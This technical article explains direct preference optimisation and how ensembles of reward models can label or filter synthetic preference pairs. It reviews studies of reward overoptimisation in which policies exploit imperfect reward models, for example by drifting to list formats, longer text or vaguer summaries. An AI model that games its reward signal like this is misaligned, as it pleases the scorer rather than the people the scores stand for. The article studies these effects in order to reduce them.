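# Filtering synthetic preference pairs with reward-model ensembles before direct preference optimisation

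## Background: preference pairs, reward models and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO does not use a reward model during training, but many developers use one beforehand to label model-generated responses and decide which of these synthetic pairs to keep. Errors in its scores can then end up in the training data.

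### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build one from a language model by putting a layer with one output on top of it. The training data contain only choices between two responses, because people find it easier to choose between two summaries than to write a good one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links these choices to scores:

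$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Developers fit the reward model by making the choices in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The difference between the two scores is the pair's margin. The loss depends only on the margins, so adding ten points to the score of every response to the same prompt does not change it.

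### From a reward to the DPO loss

In RLHF the reward model then steers the policy, which is the field's name for the language model in training. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable.

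This objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

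$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term now depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains expresses the labeller's choice through the two policies only, and fitting it to the pairs gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

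The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $r$ replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The implicit reward is positive if a response is more probable under $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference policy, and negative if it is less probable.

The gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The weight is 0.12 if the implicit reward puts the chosen response two points ahead, and 0.88 if it puts the rejected response two points ahead. This is sensible when the labels are correct, but a mislabelled pair gets the most weight when the policy had the order right. The loss also doesn't use the margin that an outside reward model gave the pair, so it treats a response that won by 0.1 points the same as one that won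 by five.

### The synthetic-data pipeline

In the original outline, people label two responses sampled from the reference policy, a job done by a model in the synthetic version. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a complete recent example, a Japanese and English model post-trained with supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) automate more of the work by having a single small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, write questions from existing documents, answer them, write a marking scheme for each question and grade its own answers.

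| Stage | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Huang and colleagues | Part of the reward model or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample responses | 4 per prompt | 32 per prompt | None |
| Score them | A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, gives 1–10 for helpfulness or 1–5 for safety | The same model grades from 0 to 2 | Gives every score |
| Form a pair | Highest score against lowest | Highest score against lowest | Its scores fix the label |
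| Discard some | Helpfulness: top score of 6 or less, or gap under 2. Safety: top score of 3 or less, or gap under 1. Both: length ratio above 1.5 | Equal scores, or lengths more than 100 words apart | Its scores decide, except in the length rules |
| Train with DPO | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | None |

The LLM-jp pipeline yielded 154,561 pairs for the eight-billion-parameter version. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, 2,667 of 4,096 medical questions remained, and the chosen responses scored 1.51 on average, compared with 0.54 for the rejected ones. Of the two values of $\beta$, 0.01 requires the policy to shift its log-probabilities fifty times further than 0.5 does to reach the same implicit reward.

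Each pipeline relies on one scorer, so there is no disagreement between scorers to measure. In the LLM-jp pipeline, gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning and filtered them. If it systematically favours worse answers, the new model probably learns that bias both by imitating those answers and from the preference pairs.

LLM-jp built a separate dataset for each of its two models from that model's own responses. Such data are called on-policy because they come from the model about to be trained. They are on-policy only at the start of training, because the responses stay fixed while the policy changes. In iterative versions of DPO, the newly trained policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the scorer grades the answers, and another round of training follows. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech,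 and Vision Tasks*, class these as online methods, whereas offline methods train on a fixed dataset. When the scorer is a reward model, its scores in each round influence the responses it grades in later rounds.

### Why a label can be wrong

Human labels are noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, report that annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time, and they flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments to simulate this noise. Systematic errors are worse. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe a project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of the article. The project's researchers attributed this to labellers who, under time pressure, had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Labellers also differ in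 reliability, and the statistical model in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows for some who tend to prefer the worse response. A reward model can learn all these errors from its training data, and it makes further errors on responses unlike those it was trained on.

Other labels are doubtful because the two responses are about equally good, or because reasonable people want different things. Gleave and Irving separate the two sources of doubt. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves, which would remain however many comparisons one collected. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, splits the variance of a label along the same line. For $K$ reward models that give probabilities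 $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that the first response is better, with average $\bar p$, the split is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Suppose four reward models all give a 50% probability that the first response is preferred. The total uncertainty is 0.25, and the epistemic part is zero because the models agree. Now suppose two models give 95% and two give 5%. The average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.2025 of it is epistemic because the models make confident, opposite predictions, and half of them must be wrong.

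A 50% prediction from a single reward model does not distinguish between these situations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that a reward model trained on pooled labels cannot distinguish unanimous annotators from evenly split ones. That seems too strong, because evenly split labels push a Bradley-Terry margin towards zero while unanimous ones push it up, and Gleave and Irving found the averaged probabilities of their reward models well calibrated. The claim fits better where developers reduce several votes to a majority verdict before training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) avoids that reduction by turning several annotations of one comparison into a soft label, so seven votes out of ten would count as 0.7 rather than as a win.

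This distinction matters for a filter because more labels can resolve epistemic uncertainty, but for a pair of equally good responses they would only confirm the tie. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty while generating preference data, to help choose what to label.

### Ensembles, and how their members come to differ

An ensemble is a set of reward models or judges that score the same responses. The spread of their scores, called disagreement, serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The quality of this estimate depends on how much the members differ, because five copies of one model would always agree.

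The easiest way to make ensemble members differ is to change the random seed. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, each with a different random initialisation of the final layer and a different order of examples. Gleave and Irving also varied the data. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of two or zero, so that each member learned from about half of the set. Training on less data makes each member weaker, which is why Coste and colleagues used the full set for every member. In Gleave and Irving's own test, the resampling brought no significant gain.

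Other designs save computation by sharing most of the network. *RewardUQ* lists small separate output heads on one frozen language model, low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that one model gives several answers. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads on one shared model take up 9.34 gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 for ten separate models.

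Reward models built from the same pretrained model make a less diverse ensemble. Gleave and Irving started all their ensemble members from one pretrained model and found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between the members' disagreement and actual error. They suspected that the shared starting point kept the correlation low. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuning each of them five times into a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but two models with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed also generalised better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed. Few developers can afford to pretrain five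 models, so the obvious substitute is to combine reward models built from different base models, though these may still have errors in common.

Bradley-Terry training fixes only the margin between two responses' scores, so two reward models can differ by a constant on the same prompt. If one model scores two responses 1 and 3 and another scores them 11 and 13, the models differ by ten points on each response but give the same margin. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, and *RewardUQ* does the same. A filter can also avoid this offset by measuring disagreement on the margin, where the constant cancels.

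None of this establishes which ensemble makes the best filter. In *RewardUQ*, no method performed best in every comparison, and the starting model often affected the results more than the method did. *RewardUQ* also does not train a policy on the results.

### Caution before training

Coste and colleagues used their ensemble during reward maximisation. When its members disagreed about a response, the response received a score below their average, so the policy gained less by producing it. DPO has no such score to lower, so pessimism has to be applied earlier, to the labels or the choice of pairs. Discarding uncertain data and penalising it differ at least in timing, though *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) treats them as interchangeable when it proposes to "discard or penalize data with highly uncertain reward predictions". In reinforcement learning, the ensemble scores whatever the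 policy produces next, including responses that result from earlier scoring errors. An ensemble that filters a dataset scores the old policy's responses once, or once per round, and cannot influence the training that follows.

Choosing among a few responses, however, applies only mild pressure. Keeping the best of $n$ moves the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is 0.64 for the four responses of LLM-jp and 2.5 for 32, against 8.4 for the 12,500 responses at the far end of Coste and colleagues' experiments. But DPO does more than imitate the chosen responses, and it can move the policy well beyond them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality under DPO also rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its reference, even though DPO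 uses no explicit reward model. This raises the question of whether caution in building the pairs can serve the same purpose as caution in maximising a reward.

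## Overoptimisation measured with and without an explicit reward model

Overoptimisation is the fall in true quality that occurs when training or selection optimises an imperfect preference signal too far. Measuring it requires quality judgements on many thousands of responses, which would be too expensive to collect from people. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that use a large reward model's scores in place of human judgements.

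### A reward model in place of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the true, or gold, reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against one smaller model's score at a time, called the proxy reward, and tracked both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

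They applied two kinds of pressure. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the weights step by step. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

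Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the DPO loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gold reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed it with a run up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies reached higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so only $\beta$ varied with proxy size.

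In these terms, an ensemble protects a policy if it raises the peak and moves it further out, or removes the decline within the range tested. A KL penalty did neither in this experiment, because it stopped the policy at an earlier point on the same curve, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in reward, so KL is a poor way to compare overoptimisation between methods.

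Simple noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. A response with proxy reward $\hat x$ then has an expected gold reward of

$$\hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, gold reward rises by half a point for every extra point of proxy reward. The measured fall in gold reward must therefore come from another kind of error, such as errors concentrated among the responses with the highest proxy scores.

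### Three rules for combining five scores

Coste and colleagues recreated the experiment with open models to test ensembles. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models were Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a project for simulating human feedback. Each ensemble had five members, trained on responses to 46,000 prompts, once with clean labels and once with a quarter of the labels flipped.

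For members $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the three rules for combining scores are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

UWO stands for uncertainty-weighted optimisation. It subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a chosen weight $\lambda$. An invented example with $\lambda = 0.5$ shows how the rules can reverse an order:

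| | Scores of the five members | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.68 |

The mean ranks B higher because of one member's 7, and a policy that maximises the mean can exploit that member. Coste and colleagues therefore count only the other two rules as conservative. Worst-case scoring has no weight to tune, but one member's unduly low score can give a good response a low ensemble score. UWO is sensitive to scale: doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the penalty. Bradley-Terry training also permits a constant offset in each member's scores. These offsets don't change how the mean ranks responses to one prompt, but the worst-case rule may follow whichever member has the lowest offset.

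In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules beat the average single reward model. They improved final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, although the maximum given in the paper's abstract is 70%. Gold reward did not decline under the two conservative rules, even at 12,500 responses per prompt, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

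Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced the decline in gold reward but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which kept the gold reward well below what the ensembles reached. The ensembles therefore provided a benefit that early stopping could not. The result held with 35% of the labels flipped, and also when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

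Disagreement among the ensemble members during training suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean, but only by about 20% under UWO. Maximising the mean led the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed, and UWO's penalty lowered the reward for those responses.

How much of the benefit comes from pessimism, and how much from averaging five scores? Coste and colleagues also report how often the gold model preferred an ensemble's response to a single reward model's. With 25% label noise, the win rates were:

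| Method and size of the reward models | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, pessimism improved on averaging by 0.4 to 3.6 points. In PPO it improved on averaging by about seven or eight points, compared with a spread of three to four points across the single reward models. Picking pairs from a few responses applies milder optimisation pressure, so averaging alone may provide most of an ensemble's benefit, at least before DPO trains on the pairs.

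A developer could not use validation loss to pick the most robust member and discard the rest, because the reward model with the highest loss in one ensemble did not overoptimise. Larger ensembles helped up to four members, but a fifth added little.

The gold reward also misses some errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The UWO policy gave a more varied answer, but it placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Coste and colleagues describe the samples from the conservative rules as strong.

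### Diversity helps, but some errors remain

Randomly flipped labels are a convenient test for an ensemble because they contain no consistent mistake for all members to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached more negative conclusions about ensembles. They compared single reward models with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, and they evaluated the results with a larger reward model, T5-XXL.

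In best-of-64 sampling with the largest proxy reward models, summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the initial policy's summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model. Both ensembles scored each summary by the mean of their members' rewards. For the separately pretrained ensemble, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. More conservative scoring did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models.

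Reinforcement learning made the differences much larger. The table gives T5-XXL's average reward for policies trained to be helpful assistants against the smallest reward models, with the ensembles again using the mean:

| KL penalty | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

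Under a strong penalty, the choice of reward made little difference. As the penalty weakened, the single model failed first, and the separately pretrained ensemble reached the highest reward before it also declined. At the weakest penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the reward from 0.04 to 0.24 for the shared-pretraining ensemble but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for the separately pretrained one. For this task, the choice of ensemble members mattered more than the degree of pessimism.

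T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, as a judge. Under PaLM 2's judgements, reinforcement learning showed more overoptimisation than under T5-XXL's. The same risk arises in any test of an ensemble filter if the final judge was trained on the same labels as the filter.

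The researchers also looked for changes in the policies' outputs that the ensemble failed to prevent:

- The share of helpful-assistant answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in both the preferred and the rejected responses of the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post doubled too.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because a summary that asserts little has little to get wrong.

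The ensembles in this analysis averaged the scores of separately pretrained members. Only three of the five members drove the share of responses written as lists to around 50%, so a worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, might have resisted that habit better. For the factual summaries, every member rewarded the same shortcut, and ensembles brought little improvement. Ensemble members can disagree little on responses far from their training data because they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

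### DPO also declines

Rafailov and colleagues traced the rise and fall of quality under DPO in their 2024 experiments. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using three loss functions. All three depend on the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With that difference written as $m$, the losses are

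$$\text{DPO: } -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \text{IPO: } (m-1)^2, \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\, 1-m)$$

The DPO loss keeps falling however large $m$ becomes. The identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss is lowest at $m = 1$ and penalises any excess, while the sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) loss stops rewarding a larger $m$ once $m$ reaches 1.

The researchers trained each combination of loss and model size with seven values of $\beta$. A small $\beta$ gives the policy a wide KL budget, so it can move far from its reference. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset, and the policy's win rate served as a substitute for a gold reward. Each evaluation used only 256 prompts, which leaves a standard error of about three percentage points near a 50% win rate. A single dip is therefore weak evidence, but the same rise and fall in win rate recurred across losses and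 model sizes, and again for DPO and SLiC with a Gemma 2 model on a different dataset.

Policies with wide KL budgets reached their best win rate after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept rising. The peak came after roughly 23,000 pairs, before the policy had trained on any pair twice, so repetition cannot have caused the decline. The smallest models moved furthest from their reference and began to decline almost at once. IPO kept the KL divergence lower, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

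Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The fit is therefore weak evidence that performance declines for the same reason under DPO and reinforcement learning.

For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the implicit reward ordered the pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these statistics were of little use for detecting overoptimisation. How well DPO fits the filtered pairs may therefore be a poor way to judge a filter. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the decline remained and may have worsened.

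### When the comparisons are unreliable

People made the summary comparisons, with an unknown number of errors, so those experiments cannot show how much of the decline wrong labels caused. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, varied label quality directly. They used a small language model to supervise a larger one on tasks such as grade-school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The small model wrote the example solutions for supervised fine-tuning, and a classifier built from the same small model chose between the larger model's answers.

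For the mathematics task, the researchers compared this unreliable judge with an oracle that always preferred the better answer and with an equal mixture of the two. A smaller $\beta$ consistently gave better results with the oracle, but with the unreliable judge a small $\beta$ made the model worse and only a suitably large one improved it. Because only the source of the labels changed, the comparison is good evidence that wrong labels can cause DPO to overoptimise.

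The larger model had learned mistakes from the small model's solutions, and a large $\beta$ regularised too strongly to allow the big changes needed to correct them. Across mathematics, database queries and instruction following, DPO improved little or not at all on supervised fine-tuning when both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable.

These runs already included a filter. Ye and colleagues sampled six answers per prompt, formed three pairs from them and kept the 15% of pairs on which the judge was most confident. In one mathematics setting, accuracy after a round of DPO was 36% with this filter and 32% with all pairs, but DPO still needed strong regularisation with the filter. The filtered run also made far fewer updates, because it used the same number of epochs on far fewer pairs. Since DPO can peak after a quarter of an epoch, some of the four-point gain may have come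 from stopping sooner rather than from better labels.

The filter relied on one judge's confidence, which can be high even when the judge is wrong. An ensemble would catch such mistakes if its other members disagreed, but Ye and colleagues did not test one. Their proposed alternative, iterative label refinement, instead uses the judge's comparisons to decide whether a model-written answer should replace an existing demonstration. They then retrain the model from its pretrained state on the revised demonstrations. This beat DPO in all four settings with a small model as supervisor.

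Ye and colleagues also collected demonstrations and comparisons from people working under time limits. DPO with a small $\beta$ improved quickly and then stalled. This is closer to the results with reliable labels than to those with the small judge. They suggest that people could still compare the answers fairly well in under a minute.

### Wrong labels and uncovered responses

DPO would have a second problem even with perfect labels, because its loss depends on the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, not on their combined probability. If one policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3 and the rejected response 0.2, and another gives them 0.03 and 0.02, both have the same loss on this pair. But the first leaves 0.5 for all other responses, while the second leaves 0.95. The pair does not determine where the additional 0.45 goes, and it may go to responses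 that nobody has compared.

Rafailov and colleagues show more generally that infinitely many solutions can fit the preference data equally well, and that some of them favour responses outside the data. Real datasets leave many such solutions possible because they cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and responses. The researchers also demonstrated the effect in a small artificial task, where they trained a recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, first on three demonstrations and then on a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside that pair, and repeated DPO runs moved it in different ways. The single preference was labelled correctly, so label error cannot explain the shift.

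The tree experiment had no measure of quality, so it shows that probability moves to responses outside the dataset but not that the policy gets worse. Some of this movement is desirable, because a better policy has to produce responses that the dataset lacks. But offline DPO has no reward model to score them.

An ensemble filter can remove wrong labels that its members disagree about. It does not directly constrain the policy on responses that no pair covers, and removing pairs may leave the policy even less constrained. For example, Ye and colleagues' filter kept 15% of the pairs. With three pairs per prompt, that leaves an average of 0.45, so at least 55% of the prompts contributed nothing to DPO. A language model generalises between prompts, which reduces the effect, but the policy still has fewer comparisons to learn from.

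The discarded pairs are also unlikely to be random. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less as reinforcement learning moved the policy's responses away from the original ones. A filter based on disagreement would therefore tend to discard pairs with unfamiliar responses. DPO would then get no information about those responses, which is a weaker safeguard than the low scores they would receive in reinforcement learning.

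Removing pairs could also have the opposite effect, because at a fixed number of epochs, fewer pairs mean fewer updates and less opportunity for the policy to drift. None of these experiments measures which effect is larger.

### The missing test

Researchers have continued to study ensembles of explicit reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a mixture-of-experts reward model, reviews more varied designs that need less compute, including a single model made by averaging the weights of several. According to *UMM-RM*, one comparison found ensembles of low-rank adapters more effective against reward hacking than separate linear heads. These designs are meant to improve the score that a policy maximises in reinforcement learning, and their results do not necessarily apply to a fixed set of preference pairs.

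None of the studies above trains DPO on pairs labelled by an ensemble and then measures the policy with an independent gold reward. Filtered DPO comes closer because it includes a gold-reward test, but it uses a single reward model for selection.

A convincing test would compare pairs filtered by an ensemble, pairs filtered by a single reward model and pairs drawn at random. Each set would need the same number of pairs and training steps, so that the effect of a smaller dataset was not mistaken for the effect of better pairs. The test would also need to vary $\beta$ and use a gold model that was not trained on the labels used to train the filter. If the policy trained on ensemble-filtered pairs reached a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence, the ensemble's protection against overoptimisation would have carried over to DPO. If that policy only ended at a lower KL divergence on the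 same reward–KL curve, a larger $\beta$ could have achieved the same result without an ensemble.

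## How an ensemble labels, selects or discards a pair, and what DPO then learns

An ensemble gives each response several scores, but DPO needs one label per pair. A developer therefore has to choose a rule for using the scores to label or discard each pair. Rules that all seem cautious can produce different pairs from the same scores. Some of their caution is also lost in training, because the labels DPO uses record which response won but not by how much.

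### Rules for scores and rules for margins

For a fixed prompt, let $r_k(y)$ be the score that member $k$ gives to response $y$. Let $\bar r(y)$ be the mean over all $K$ members and $s(y)$ the standard deviation. Three rules reduce each response to one number and mark the response with the higher number as chosen:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r(y), \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_k r_k(y), \qquad \text{lower bound: } \bar r(y) - \lambda\, s(y)$$

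The minimum is the worst-case rule from the reinforcement-learning experiments. The lower bound resembles the uncertainty-weighted rule of Coste and colleagues, but subtracts the standard deviation where they subtract the variance. Doubling every score also doubles the standard deviation, so the ranking by lower bound stays the same.

Two further rules work on the pair itself. For responses $a$ and $b$, member $k$ gives the margin $m_k = r_k(a) - r_k(b)$. Let $\bar m$ be the mean of these margins and $s_m$ their standard deviation, with $a$ as the response that the mean favours. The rules are

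$$\text{unanimity: keep if } \min_k m_k > 0, \qquad \text{margin against spread: keep if } \bar m > \kappa\, s_m$$

An invented example with three reward models and four responses shows how the rules differ. The lower bound uses $\lambda = 1$.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
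| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −2.45 |

If the developer pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, the mean gives B over C. The minimum gives A over D, although model 1 scores D above A. The lower bound also gives A over D at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 0.25$ it gives B over D. The training pair can therefore depend on $\lambda$ as well as on the rule.

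The four responses form six possible pairs, shown here with the order that the mean favours:

| Pair | Margins | Mean | Spread | Unanimous | Kept at $\kappa=1$ | Kept at $\kappa=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B over C | 5.5, 3.5, 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B over D | 2, 3, 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A over D | −1, 2, 5 | 2.0 | 2.45 | No | No | No |
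| B over A | 3, 1, −1.9 | 0.7 | 2.01 | No | No | No |
| D over C | 3.5, 0.5, −2.5 | 0.5 | 2.45 | No | No | No |

Unanimity and the margin rule with $\kappa = 1$ give the same result here, but they can differ. Margins of 0.1, 0.1 and 5 are unanimous but fail the margin rule, because their mean of 1.73 is smaller than their standard deviation of 2.31. Margins of 4, 4 and −0.1 pass the margin rule even though one is negative. No margin can lie more than $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations below the mean, so the margin rule accepts only unanimous pairs when $\kappa$ is at least $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 1.41 for three models and 3 for ten. Unanimity also gets stricter as the ensemble grows, because each added model can cause a pair to be rejected.

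### Why the spread of a margin differs from the spread of a score

B and D are the two responses on which the models disagree most, with standard deviations of 2.01 and 2.45. Yet the margin between them has a spread of only 0.50. The relation between these numbers is

$$s_m^2 = s(a)^2 + s(b)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(a), r(b)\big)$$

where the covariance measures how far the members' scores for the two responses rise and fall together. Model 1 scores both B and D high, and model 3 scores both low, so most of the disagreement cancels. Without any covariance, the spread of the margin would be 3.17. A filter that removed every response with a high score variance would discard B and D, and with them a comparison on which the models nearly agree.

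Bradley-Terry training permits constant offsets, which also make scores move together. Suppose model 3's scores for all four responses rise by ten points. Its ranking and margins stay the same, so nothing changes under unanimity or the margin rule. But the minimum and the lower bound now both give B over C instead of A over D.

A developer could anchor the scores during training, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, or subtract each model's average score over the four responses. After this subtraction, taking the minimum across models selects B over C, whether or not ten points have been added to model 3's scores. The original choice of A over D therefore depended on all three models sharing a zero point. But subtracting the average makes a response's score depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

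### How far identically trained reward models disagree

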